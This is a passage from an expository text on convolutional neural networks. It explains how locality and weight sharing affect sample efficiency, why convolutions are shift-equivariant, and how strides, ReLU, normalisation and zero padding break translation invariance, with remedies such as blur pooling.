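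For the last two networks, the number of examples happens to match the number of weights, but the proof relies on what an equivariant training algorithm can learn from each example, not on counting weights. The lower bounds would not hold for an algorithm that forced the fully connected network to imitate a convolution.

Proving that one network needs more examples than another requires a lower bound for the first and an upper bound for the second. Lahoti and colleagues provide both. They show that a locally connected network can learn the task with about k(k + d) examples, or 5,824 in the same units. This upper bound is more than three times the network's lower bound but far below the fully connected network's 110,592, so locality helps even without weight sharing.

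The proof for the convolutional network follows two steps of gradient descent. After the first step, the filter matches the signal only weakly, but well enough for the threshold to remove most of the patches that contain only noise. This leaves less noise in the gradient, so the second step brings the filter close to the signal. The proof needs k more examples than the d one might expect for learning d weights. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the additional k to their way of analysing gradient descent, but they suggest that fast algorithms may actually need these examples.

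### How much faster shared weights learn

Bounds of this kind show how many examples are enough or too few, but not how the error falls during training. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) calculate the whole course of training for a simplified case. They use a teacher-student model, in which a student network trains to reproduce the labels produced by a teacher network with fixed weights. Because the teacher's weights are known, the researchers can measure exactly how close the student is to the teacher.

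The input has P positions arranged in a ring, and each position holds D random numbers. The teacher is a convolutional network with one filter. It applies the filter at every position, passes each result through an S-shaped function and adds up the outputs. The student is either convolutional or locally connected. Training uses each example only once, so the number of training steps equals the number of examples. When D is very large, random fluctuations average out and a small set of differential equations describes training exactly. Simulations already agree with the equations at D = 1,000.

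If the numbers at different positions are uncorrelated, the two students go through the same sequence of errors, but the convolutional one does so exactly P times faster:

error of locally connected student after P × t examples = error of convolutional student after t examples

With four positions, for instance, the locally connected student needs 4,000 examples to reach the error that the convolutional student reaches after 1,000. The factor P arises because the gradient of the shared weight sums over all P positions.

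The locally connected student could not catch up by taking steps P times as large. Training on one example at a time is noisy, and in the equations the effect of this noise grows with the square of the step size. Larger steps would therefore multiply the useful part of the change by P and the effect of the noise by P², whereas weight sharing multiplies both by P.

### Filters that are too large

Mori and Weber also test a convolutional student whose filter is wider than the teacher's. This student needs on the order of D log D examples, whereas one whose filter matches the teacher's width needs a number proportional to D. They found this by solving the equations numerically and have not proved it.

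The delay occurs because several solutions are equally good. Suppose the teacher's filter covers one position and the student's covers three. The student can reproduce the teacher by placing the correct weights on the left, in the middle or on the right of its filter and setting the others to zero. Early in training, the filter matches all three solutions about equally. It then settles into a state where the left and right solutions are equally strong, and the error stops falling.

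Only a small imbalance in the random starting weights can end this plateau. Its size is about 1/√D, and it grows exponentially, as e^(κα), where κ is a constant and α is the number of examples divided by D. It becomes large when

e^(κα) ≈ √D, or α ≈ (log D)/(2κ)

Multiplying α by D gives the D log D examples. The middle solution is symmetric, so the student could in principle reach it without breaking the symmetry, but for large D it never did in these calculations.

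An oversized filter is therefore only a modest disadvantage in this model, because a logarithm grows slowly and the student still finds the right solution in the end. However, the comparison includes only convolutional students, so it doesn't show what happens when a fully connected network has to learn locality without shared weights.

### When positions are correlated

In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Mori and Weber model this by giving every pair of positions the same correlation c, where c = 0 means no relation and c = 1 means identical values. The exact P-fold speed-up then disappears. With four positions, c = 0.5 and the same step size for both students, the locally connected student learned faster than the convolutional one.

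Errors in the labels make the difference clearer. Neither student can then match the teacher perfectly with a constant step size, because each wrong label pushes the weights away from the solution. Let η be the step size and σ² the variance of the errors in the labels. For small steps and teacher weights with a mean square of 1, the errors that remain after long training are

locally connected: (ησ²/π) × P/√3

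convolutional: (ησ²/π) × [P/√3 + P(P − 1)c/√(4 − c²)]

For P = 4 and c = 0.5, the convolutional student's remaining error is about 2.3 times that of the locally connected student. If the shared filter is slightly wrong, similar inputs at different positions produce similar mistakes, which add up in the output. The locally connected student's separate filters have unrelated errors, so their mistakes partly cancel.

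This comparison puts the convolutional student at a disadvantage, because the same step size doesn't suit both students. Mori and Weber repeated it with the best constant step size for each student and each length of training. The locally connected student then did better after short training and the convolutional student did better after long training, for every positive correlation they tried. The convolutional student does best with smaller steps, which reduce its remaining error, and it can use them because it learns from every position at once.

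The convolutional student takes the lead later when the correlation is stronger. For P = 4, c = 0.5, σ² = 1 and filters that cover one position, Mori and Weber's approximate formula predicts that this happens after about 2D examples, or 2,000 if D is 1,000. So in this setting the reversal affects only the early part of training, and weight sharing still does better with enough data and a well-chosen step size. When Mori and Weber replaced the S-shaped function with ReLU, simulations again showed the P-fold speed-up without correlation and the larger remaining error with it. They did not repeat the comparison of tuned step sizes for ReLU.

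### From random numbers to photographs

All of these theorems use inputs that are much simpler than images. Random numbers from a normal distribution contain no outlines, textures or objects. In the task of Lahoti and colleagues, the signal is always the same pattern and fits exactly into one patch, whereas a cat in a photograph varies in size, pose and lighting and covers many patches. Mori and Weber give distant positions the same correlation as adjacent ones, while in photographs the correlation weakens with distance. They also never reuse an example, although real training goes through the same images many times. These two papers also study networks with a single layer of filters, so their results don't cover how later layers build on earlier ones.

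Most importantly, all positions are equivalent in both of these tasks, which is what weight sharing is designed for. This is only roughly true of photographs, where the sky is usually at the top and the main subject near the middle. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much locality and weight sharing matter for real images.

Neyshabur ran such a comparison in 2020. He started from two convolutional networks without pooling. The deep one has eight convolutional layers, and the shallow one has a single convolutional layer with 9 × 9 filters. Both end in two fully connected layers. He built a locally connected and a fully connected version of each. He trained them on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 categories) and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network labelled correctly after 4,000 passes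 through the training images.

| Network | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, convolutional | 1.45 | 89.79 | 62.26 | 95.86 |
| Deep, locally connected | 3.42 | 86.07 | 55.71 | 95.85 |
| Deep, fully connected | 256 | 63.62 | 35.51 | 90.97 |
| Shallow, convolutional | 138 | 87.05 | 62.51 | 93.38 |
| Shallow, locally connected | 147 | 85.86 | 62.03 | 93.98 |
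| Shallow, fully connected | 256 | 78.63 | 51.43 | 91.80 |

Locality made a larger difference than weight sharing in almost every case. On CIFAR-10, removing weight sharing lowered the deep network's accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, and removing locality as well lowered it by another 22. On house numbers, the locally connected networks did as well as the convolutional ones or slightly better. Neyshabur gives a single figure for each case without a margin of error, so differences of less than a point mean little.

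The table also confirms that the number of weights is a poor guide to accuracy. The shallow convolutional network has about 95 times as many weights as the deep one, mostly in its fully connected layers, yet is similarly accurate. The two fully connected networks have the same number of weights, but their accuracy on CIFAR-10 differs by 15 points.

The small benefit of weight sharing in the experiment is compatible with the theory, in which sharing reduces the number of examples needed to reach a given error by as large a factor as locality does. The experiment instead measures accuracy with a fixed training set. With enough images, a locally connected network can learn similar filters at each position separately, and the accuracy gap closes. Neyshabur also used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images and may have narrowed the gap further. If the copies include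 shifted ones, as they commonly do, each filter trains on patterns that originally appeared elsewhere. Sharing would probably help more with a few hundred images per category and no augmentation.

### Local filters without the constraint

Neyshabur then asked whether a fully connected network could learn local filters on its own. Under ordinary gradient descent, the shallow network's filters gave similar weights to neighbouring pixels but still covered the whole image, so he changed the training rule. At each step, his method, β-LASSO, makes the usual correction and also moves every weight slightly towards zero, then sets any weight below a threshold to exactly zero. A connection remains only if it reduces the loss enough to offset the pull towards zero.

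With this rule, the fully connected network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.63% to 85.19%, close to the 85.86% of the locally connected version. It reached 59.56% on CIFAR-100 and 94.07% on house numbers. Neyshabur reports that these were the best results for a fully connected network at the time and about as good as those of convolutional networks in 2013.

The first-layer filters had become local, with non-zero weights only in one small region of the image. They were also sparse, skipping many pixels within that region. Neyshabur's explanation is that adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information, so a filter gains more from spreading a limited number of weights over a wider area. The method doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours, and it works equally well if the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way, so the locality must come from the images.

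This doesn't contradict the theorems about fully connected networks, because β-LASSO penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and rotation changes this sum. For example, rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and raises the sum from 1 to 1.41. The penalty thus favours filters that depend on a few individual pixels, and Li and colleagues list such penalties among the exceptions to orthogonal equivariance. The statistics of images may also help fully connected networks learn local filters. According to Mori and Weber, Ingrosso and Goldt showed in 2022 that these filters can emerge when the inputs don't follow a normal distribution. If so, theories based on normally distributed inputs may make locality look harder to learn than it is for photographs.

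Neyshabur did not try to make the network learn weight sharing as well. His theoretical analysis suggests that just encouraging weights to become equal would not improve accuracy on new images. A network with many equal weights is simpler only if a short rule describes which weights are equal. In a convolution, that rule is to repeat the same filter at every position.

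## How shared filters lead to translation invariance

Because a convolutional layer uses the same filter at every position, its output shifts when an object moves. If a cat moves ten pixels to the right, the pattern it produces in the feature maps also moves ten pixels to the right. The network should still classify the image as a cat, but it will do so reliably only if a later step ignores position.

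### Equivariance and invariance

Let Tₛ be the operation that shifts a row of pixels s places to the right, so that (Tₛx)[i] = x[i − s]. To keep the ends simple, we treat the row as a ring, where pixels that leave on the right come back in on the left. A function f, which may be a single layer or a whole network, is equivariant or invariant if one of these equations holds for every row x and every shift s:

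equivariance: f(Tₛx) = Tₛf(x)

invariance: f(Tₛx) = f(x)

A function f is equivariant to translation if shifting the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then shifting the output. It is invariant if shifting the input does not change the output. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) defines equivariance more generally as f(Tx) = T′f(x), where T transforms the input and T′, which may be a different transformation, acts on the output. Invariance is the special case in which T′ leaves the output unchanged.

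### Why a convolution is equivariant

At stride 1, a filter w with bias b computes

y[i] = b + Σ w[u] × x[i + u]

where the sum runs over u. If we replace x with the shifted row Tₛx, the output at position i becomes

b + Σ w[u] × x[i + u − s] = y[i − s]

which is the original output shifted by s. The proof works because w and b don't depend on i. In a locally connected layer they would, and the shifted pattern would meet different weights at its new position.

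The edge filter [−1, 1] from the earlier example shows this on a ring of seven pixels. The ring adds a seventh output, which compares the last pixel with the first.

| | Original row | Row shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0] |
| After the filter | [0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0] |
| After ReLU | [0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0] |
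| Maximum over all positions | 1 | 1 |
| Average over all positions | 1/7 | 1/7 |

ReLU preserves equivariance because it applies the same function at every position. A stack of equivariant layers is also equivariant, since each layer passes the shift on to the next. The same proof works in two dimensions and with several channels. Strides above 1 and the borders of real images break equivariance, as the next section explains.

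### Why every equivariant linear layer is a convolution

Conversely, any linear layer that commutes with shifts must be a convolution. A layer is linear if its output for a weighted sum of images is the same weighted sum of its outputs for each image.

To see why, feed the layer a row that is zero everywhere except for a single pixel of brightness 1 at position 0, and call the response h. If the bright pixel is at position j instead, equivariance requires the response to be h shifted by j. Any row x is a sum of single bright pixels, each multiplied by its brightness x[j], so by linearity

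y[i] = Σ x[j] × h[i − j]

where the sum runs over j. This is a convolution with the filter w[u] = h[−u]. One response therefore determines what the layer does to every possible image.

In the edge example, a bright pixel at position 3 gives [0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0], and one at position 4 gives [0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0]. Their sum is [0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0], the response to the two-pixel bright patch in the table.

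Jespersen (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, proves the same result using the layer's matrix. If the layer commutes with shifts, the matrix entries must be constant along each diagonal, which is the pattern of repeated weights we saw when writing the convolutional layer as a matrix. Jespersen also notes that the proof doesn't require small filters. The response h may cover the whole ring, so the symmetry implies weight sharing, but locality is a separate assumption. *Restore Translation Using Equivariant Neural Networks* (2023) shows that any bias the layer adds must be the same at every position.

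### Global pooling removes the position

To get from equivariance to invariance, the network has to combine the values of each channel over all positions, a step called global pooling. A shift only changes the order of the values on the ring, so their maximum and average stay the same, as in the last two rows of the table.

*Network In Network* (2013) introduced global average pooling mainly to reduce overfitting. Networks at the time usually ended in large fully connected layers, which were prone to it. The paper replaced these layers with one feature map per class and used the average of each map as the class's score. Averaging has no weights to train. The paper also lists robustness to translation as an advantage.

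*Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) emphasises that the average is useful only if a nonlinear function comes between it and the last convolution. Without ReLU, the edge filter's outputs on a ring always add up to zero, since every pixel counts once with weight 1 and once with weight −1, so the average would be zero whether or not the image contained an edge.

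*Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) tested global average pooling on CIFAR-10 with a network that never downsamples its feature maps. Shifting the image within the canvas never changed the network's top prediction.

### What a fully connected final layer does instead

The small CIFAR-10 classifier has no global pooling and passes its last grid to a fully connected layer as a list of 2,048 numbers. When the object moves, the numbers move to other places in the list, where they are multiplied by different weights. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) identifies this as a common way for networks to lose translational symmetry.

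In the edge example, suppose a final unit has weights v₁ to v₇, one for each position. Its weighted sum is v₂ for the original row and v₃ for the shifted one. The sum is the same for every shift only if all seven weights are equal, in which case the unit computes a multiple of the average. Training can push the weights towards this solution, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) makes this precise with kernel theory, which describes a network by the similarity it assigns to each pair of images. If the network ends in a fully connected layer, the similarity between two shifted copies of an image depends on how far apart the copies are. With global average pooling instead, every pair of shifted copies has the same similarity, so the network can't distinguish them.

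The difference also appears in trained networks. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) trained networks on randomly transformed handwritten digits, then used a generative model to produce images that matched the values in a late layer. For the network with global pooling, the generated digits appeared in varying places, so the layer no longer held the position. Without global pooling, the digits appeared in the right place, so the final layer still had to learn to ignore position. That network classified 98.7% of digits correctly, compared with 98.9% for the network with global pooling and 95.0% for a fully connected network.

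### Whole pixels and fractions of a pixel

The proofs so far cover shifts by whole pixels, but a real object can move by any distance. McGreivy and Hakim (2022), in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations*, show that equivariance fails for shifts that are not a whole number of pixels, even without strides or borders.

In one example, a camera records a sharp edge between dark and light with four pixels, each of which stores the average brightness over its width. If the edge lies exactly between two pixels, the camera records [0, 0, 1, 1]. The layer doubles the difference between neighbouring pixels, adds a bias of −1 and applies ReLU. At the edge this gives 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so the layer detects it. If the edge moves half a pixel to the right, the camera records [0, 0, 0.5, 1]. Both nonzero differences are 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the layer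 detects nothing. Global pooling doesn't help, because the maximum has dropped from 1 to 0.

A better filter can reduce the problem but can't remove it, because the camera has already lost some of the information. The pixels [0, 0.5, 1] could come from a sharp edge in the middle of the second pixel or from a grey stripe exactly one pixel wide. If the scene moves half a pixel to the right, the sharp edge gives [0, 0, 1] and the grey stripe gives [0, 0.25, 0.75]. The original pixels alone don't determine which of these results is correct. For this reason, McGreivy and Hakim recommend the term "shift equivariance" for what convolutional layers have, and "translation equivariance" for the continuous property that they lack.

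### What invariance discards

Global pooling discards an object's position, and it can also discard how the object's parts are arranged. For example, suppose one channel detects rising edges and another detects falling edges. A bright stripe, [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0], and a dark one, [1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1], each contain one rising and one falling edge, but in opposite order. After global pooling, each channel has the same value for both rows, so no later layer can tell the stripes apart.

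A second convolution before the pooling solves this. Suppose it adds the rising-edge value at one position to the falling-edge value two positions further right, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It then gives 1 at one position for the bright stripe and 0 everywhere for the dark one. Global pooling preserves this difference and loses only arrangements that no earlier unit has detected. The second filter can tell the stripes apart because the first layer is equivariant and keeps the distance between the edges. Cohen and Welling give this as the reason equivariance is generally more useful than invariance inside a network.

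For some tasks, the output should shift with the input instead of being invariant. In segmentation, if a tumour moves, its outline has to move with it. A segmentation network therefore uses equivariant layers all the way to the output, with no global pooling at the end. Object detectors also have to locate objects. In physics, Jespersen makes the same distinction for rotations of a molecule, which leave its total energy unchanged but rotate the force on each atom.

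### The same construction for rotations

An ordinary convolution is not equivariant to rotations. If we rotate an image by 90 degrees, a filter for vertical edges responds to what used to be horizontal edges, so its new feature map is not a rotated version of the old one. Cohen and Welling show that we would get the same new map by turning the filter 90 degrees the opposite way, applying it to the original image, and then rotating the result as we rotated the image. If the layer applies all four rotated copies of the filter, rotating the image therefore only rotates the four maps and changes their order.

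Their group convolution builds this in by sharing weights across orientations as well as positions. Let g be any combination of a shift and a rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees, and let g⁻¹ undo it. The first layer computes

y(g) = Σ x(p) × w(g⁻¹p)

where the sum runs over all pixels p. If g is only a shift, this is an ordinary convolution. Rotations add three more maps for each filter, with no additional weights. The proof of equivariance is the same as for shifts, with g in place of the position i.

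From the second layer on, the input has four maps per channel, one for each orientation, so each filter needs a separate pattern for each map. To rotate a filter, the layer turns each pattern by 90 degrees and moves it to the map for the next orientation. A filter that detects a corner from two edges at right angles will then detect the corner in all four orientations. To make the final output invariant, the network pools over orientations as well as positions.

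Cohen and Welling tested this on 62,000 handwritten digits, each rotated by a random angle. Each filter spans four times as many maps per channel, so they halved the number of filters in each layer to keep the number of weights about the same.

| Network | Errors on rotated digits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutions | 5.03% |
| Group convolutions, pooling over rotations after every layer | 3.21% |
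| Group convolutions, pooling over rotations only at the end | 2.28% |

The best earlier result was 3.98%. The second row shows the disadvantage of introducing invariance too early. Pooling after every layer discards each part's orientation before later layers can compare it with those of the other parts.

On CIFAR-10, Cohen and Welling also included mirror images, which gave eight versions of each filter. The error of a 44-layer ResNet fell from 9.45% to 6.46%, or from 5.61% to 4.94% when the training images included flipped and slightly shifted copies. Photographs are usually upright, so the task as a whole is not symmetric under rotation. The benefit may come from smaller patterns such as edges and corners, which occur in many orientations.

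The method needs transformations that map the pixel grid onto itself. A rotation by 30 degrees doesn't, so it causes the same kind of problem as a shift by half a pixel. *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks* (Kondor and Trivedi, 2018) also proves the converse for compact groups, a broad class of transformations, so in this setting a network is equivariant if and only if each of its layers is a generalised convolution.

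### What an exactly invariant network can memorise

Large networks can often memorise their training images, even with random labels. An exactly invariant network can't do this if the training set contains two shifted copies of one picture with different labels, because it gives both the same output. If the copies have the same label, learning one is enough.

In *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026) calculate a network size sufficient to label every training image correctly when there are two classes. They construct the network directly instead of training it by gradient descent. The first layer has random filters as large as the image. Each filter in the second layer is built from one training image of the positive class. It responds to that image, to similar images and to shifted copies of either, but to nothing in the negative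 class. After global max pooling, the network labels an image positive if any of these filters has responded.

The number of second-layer filters therefore depends on how many groups of similar images are needed to cover the positive class. A group can be large if its images are far from the negative class, but has to be small near the boundary. Adding more images to an existing group doesn't require a larger network. For handwritten digits, large groups covered about 90% of the images, and beyond that each additional filter accounted for only one more image. For CIFAR-10, large groups covered only around 40%.

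On the original images, invariance brought little benefit. For digits, the invariant network needed fewer second-layer filters than a fully connected network built in the same way, but for CIFAR-10 it needed slightly more, and it had more weights in total on both. Dirksen and colleagues suggest this is because the objects are already centred, so there are few shifted copies to group together. When they expanded each dataset to contain every image in four horizontal positions, the fully connected network needed 3.98 times as many second-layer units as the invariant one for digits and 3.92 times for CIFAR-10, close to the number of positions. These results concern fitting the training images and don't measure accuracy on new ones.

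### What equivariance and locality predict about image restoration

Convolutional networks can also repair images, for example by removing noise, sharpening blur or filling in a missing region. In *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) derive formulas for what such a network should output. They find the function with the lowest average squared error on the training set, first among all functions, then among equivariant ones, then among those that are both equivariant and local.

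Without constraints, the best function returns a weighted average of the training images, with more weight on those more likely to have produced the damaged input. As the noise goes to zero, the output becomes the nearest training image, so this function can only memorise. Equivariance alone changes little, because the function then averages over all shifted copies of the training images.

Locality makes the important difference, because the function has to choose each pixel separately, based only on the patch around it. For noise removal, the restored value at position i is

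Σ x[j] × weight(i, j, x)

where the sum runs over every position j in every training image x. The weight is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the patch around i in the noisy image and the patch around j in the training image, and σ is the noise level. The weights add up to 1. The result is a patchwork of training patches, which can form an image unlike any in the training set.

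For example, suppose the only training image is the ring [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0], and the input is [0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0], with two bright stripes and almost no noise. The equivariant function averages two shifted copies that match equally well, one for each stripe, and returns both stripes at half brightness. The local function, with patches three pixels wide, finds a good match for each pixel separately and reproduces both stripes correctly.

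Nguyen and colleagues compared this last formula with trained networks of three designs, mostly on 32 × 32 pixel images. The formula's outputs generally matched the networks' to about 25 decibels or better, meaning a typical difference of at most about 6% of the brightness range. The three designs also produced similar outputs, which suggests that equivariance and locality matter more here than other details of the architecture.

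The match was weaker for larger patches and for new images with little noise, because these images are far from anything in the training data. Real networks produced smoother results than the formula, and smoothing the formula improved the agreement by 1 to 3 decibels. Nguyen and colleagues had modified all the networks to be strictly equivariant and to use only small patches, typically 5 × 5 pixels. An ordinary U-Net draws on a much larger part of the image, so the formula may describe it less well.

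## Where translation invariance breaks and how it is repaired

The proof that convolutions are equivariant assumes that filters move one pixel at a time, that the object moves by whole pixels, and that the image wraps around at its edges. Most real networks meet none of these conditions. They shrink the grid with strides and pooling, process photographs of objects that can move by fractions of a pixel, and pad the borders with zeros.

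### Downsampling and aliasing

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, shows the effect of pooling on a row of eight pixels, [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1]. Max pooling with a window of 2 and a stride of 2 gives [0, 1, 0, 1]. Shifting the row one pixel to the left, with the first pixel wrapping around to the end, changes the output to [1, 1, 1, 1].

As with a strided convolution, we can split max pooling with stride 2 into taking the maximum of each neighbouring pair at every position and then keeping only every second result.

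| | Original row | Row shifted one pixel left |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1] | [0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0] |
| Maximum at every position | [0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0] |
| Every second value | [0, 1, 0, 1] | [1, 1, 1, 1] |
| Global average | 0.5 | 1 |

The first step is equivariant because the whole pattern just moves one place to the left. The second step breaks equivariance because the shifted pattern is sampled at different points. Global average pooling can't correct this afterwards, since the average has already changed from 0.5 to 1.

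The sampling theorem from signal processing explains when this happens. Any signal is a sum of slow and fast waves. Regularly spaced samples determine the signal only if there are more than two for each cycle of its fastest wave. If there are fewer, the fast wave looks like a slower one in the samples, an effect called aliasing, which also makes wheels sometimes seem to turn backwards in films.

In the example, the map of maximums averages 0.75. One of its component waves alternates between −0.25 and +0.25 from one position to the next, so a full cycle takes two positions. A stride of 2 samples this wave once per cycle, so it picks up either only the low points or only the high points. The sampled wave is therefore constant, which changes the average to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the original row and 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 for the shifted one.

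A shift by two pixels would have caused no problem, because the pattern would have met the grid at the same points. The strides of successive downsampling layers multiply. The small CIFAR-10 classifier pools three times, so the feature maps after its last pooling are exactly equivariant only to shifts by multiples of eight pixels. Even ignoring the borders, this is one in 64 of the possible two-dimensional shifts. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give a combined stride of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a large photograph classifier, which leaves one shift in 3,600.

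How much a stride matters also depends on how sharply the channel responds. Azulay and Weiss compare two kinds of detector for a part of an object. One responds only when the part is exactly in the centre of its field, so a stride of 2 either keeps this single response or loses it. The other's response rises and falls gradually as the part moves past. The individual values in its map still change when the object moves, but Azulay and Weiss prove that their sum over the coarse grid stays the same if the map contains no spatial frequencies too high for that grid to represent.

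### Nonlinear functions and normalisation

ReLU creates high frequencies that were not in its input, so blurring the image at the start cannot prevent aliasing as it could if the network consisted only of weighted sums. When ReLU cuts off the negative half of a smooth wave, it leaves sharp corners. These contain arbitrarily high frequencies, some of them too high for the grid to represent, however fine it is.

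This is why a convolutional layer can fail for half-pixel shifts even at stride 1, as in McGreivy and Hakim's camera example. It also makes strides more harmful. Azulay and Weiss show that computing later layers on a coarse grid gives the same values as computing them on the full grid, with suitably spread-out filters, and then discarding most of the results. A stride therefore aliases the fast waves that a later ReLU adds, just as it aliases those already present.

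Some kinds of normalisation have the same effect. Layer normalisation, which transformers and ConvNeXt use, divides the values at each position by their standard deviation across the channels. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this rescales every position differently and so breaks equivariance to fractional shifts. They use one standard deviation for the whole layer instead. Batch normalisation doesn't cause this problem after training, because it then multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another.

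### How zero padding reveals position

Zero padding breaks equivariance even without strides or fractional shifts. Suppose a row of seven pixels has one zero added at each end, and the filter is [0, 0, 1]. Each output equals the pixel to its right, so the filter shifts the row one place to the left. If the only bright pixel, with value 1, is at position 7, it moves to position 6 and the maximum over the output is 1. If it is at position 1, it is shifted out of the row and the maximum is 0, so the two positions give different results even after global max pooling.

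A stack of such layers can do this further from the border, because each layer moves the pattern by another pixel, and after a stride each step covers a larger distance in the original image. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, measured how far the effect reaches. They shrank 3,000 photographs to 56 × 56 pixels, placed each in the top-left or bottom-right corner of a black 112 × 112 square, and had a network classify the images by corner. An invariant network would do no better than chance, but a network with one layer of 5 × 5 filters and global max pooling classified every image correctly.

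They then added black borders of up to 512 pixels on all sides. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, could still identify the corner with a border of 128 pixels. In a standard 224 × 224 input, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from the border, so position is available everywhere in the image. A network whose receptive fields cover only 33 × 33 pixels failed when the photograph was far from the border. Networks with random filters could use position only fairly close to the border. Networks trained on ImageNet could use it further away, even without training on this task, and networks trained on the corner task could use it furthest away.

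In a second experiment, Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether networks use absolute position when the task doesn't depend on it. The network had to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were always near the top, and pairs with red on the right were always near the bottom. One set of test images kept this arrangement and another reversed it.

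| Padding | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| One row of zeros | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrapped around | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Two rows of zeros | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With no padding or with the usual row of zeros, the networks learned to use the height of the blocks instead of their order. Wrapping the image around prevented this but made the task harder, because blocks near one side can then appear next to those on the other.

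Kayhan and van Gemert recommend the version in the last row, full convolution. For 3 × 3 filters it adds two rows of zeros on each side, so every weight of the filter passes over every pixel and the output is slightly larger than the input. In the one-dimensional example, the bright pixel from position 1 would land in an additional output position. Training a ResNet-50 this way took 15% longer. Full convolution raised its ImageNet accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% with only 50 training images per class, but made little difference with the full training set.

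Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, found that wider padding gives a network more information about position. They froze trained networks and attached a small module that had to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the feature maps. Its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for a 152-layer ResNet, compared with 0.01 when the module had no padding and was given only the image. Removing the zero padding from VGG-16 reduced the correlation to 0.38. Adding padding to the image-only module raised its correlation to 0.27 with one row of zeros and 0.40 with two.

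The two results are probably compatible, because they concern different kinds of position information. Kayhan and van Gemert asked whether an object's position on a black background affects the output after global pooling, while Islam and colleagues asked whether the values at one place in a feature map reveal where that place is. In a photograph that fills the frame, a wide band of zeros is easy to detect, and later layers can pass this information inwards. Consistent with this, position was easier to read from the deeper layers of VGG-16, with a correlation of 0.10 after the first block of layers and 0.66 after the last.

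### How often a small shift changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss measured the combined effect of these causes in six networks pretrained on ImageNet. They took 1,000 photographs, shifted each by one pixel and counted how often the network's top prediction changed. In one test, they cropped a random square from the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and repeated this with the square shifted one pixel diagonally. In another, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and shifted it by one pixel. People can't see the difference between the two images in either test.

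The table shows results for five of the networks. Some come from PyTorch and others from Keras, another software library, and the versions differ in their trained weights.

| Network | Moved crop | Small photograph on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG-16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

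The highest rates in the study were about 30%. Azulay and Weiss used the same kind of small shift for every image instead of searching for one that would fool the network, so these were not worst cases.

Researchers trained a separate classifier on the output of each of several layers to find where the network loses invariance. For classifiers on early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time. The rate rose with depth, as one would expect if each stride and each ReLU further reduces invariance.

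These networks are all from the 2010s, but the standard layers still have the same weakness. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) says that the usual pooling operations are neither fully equivariant nor invariant and often respond inconsistently to slightly shifted images.

### Blurring before downsampling

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it, which removes the high frequencies. Early convolutional networks did this to some extent with average pooling. Designers later preferred max pooling because it gave better accuracy, and they treated blurring and max pooling as alternatives. Zhang's method combines them by taking the maximum at every position, blurring the result and then discarding every second value.

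With the blur filter [1, 2, 1]/4, each value becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. On the ring of eight pixels this gives:

| | Original row | Row shifted one pixel left |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum at every position | [0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0] |
| After the blur | [0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75] | [0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5] |
| Every second value | [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] | [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75] |
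| Global average | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The two outputs still differ, but they are much closer than [0, 1, 0, 1] and [1, 1, 1, 1]. Their averages are now equal because the filter removes the alternating wave completely. Where the wave is at +0.25, both neighbours are at −0.25, so half of the centre value plus a quarter of each neighbour adds up to zero.

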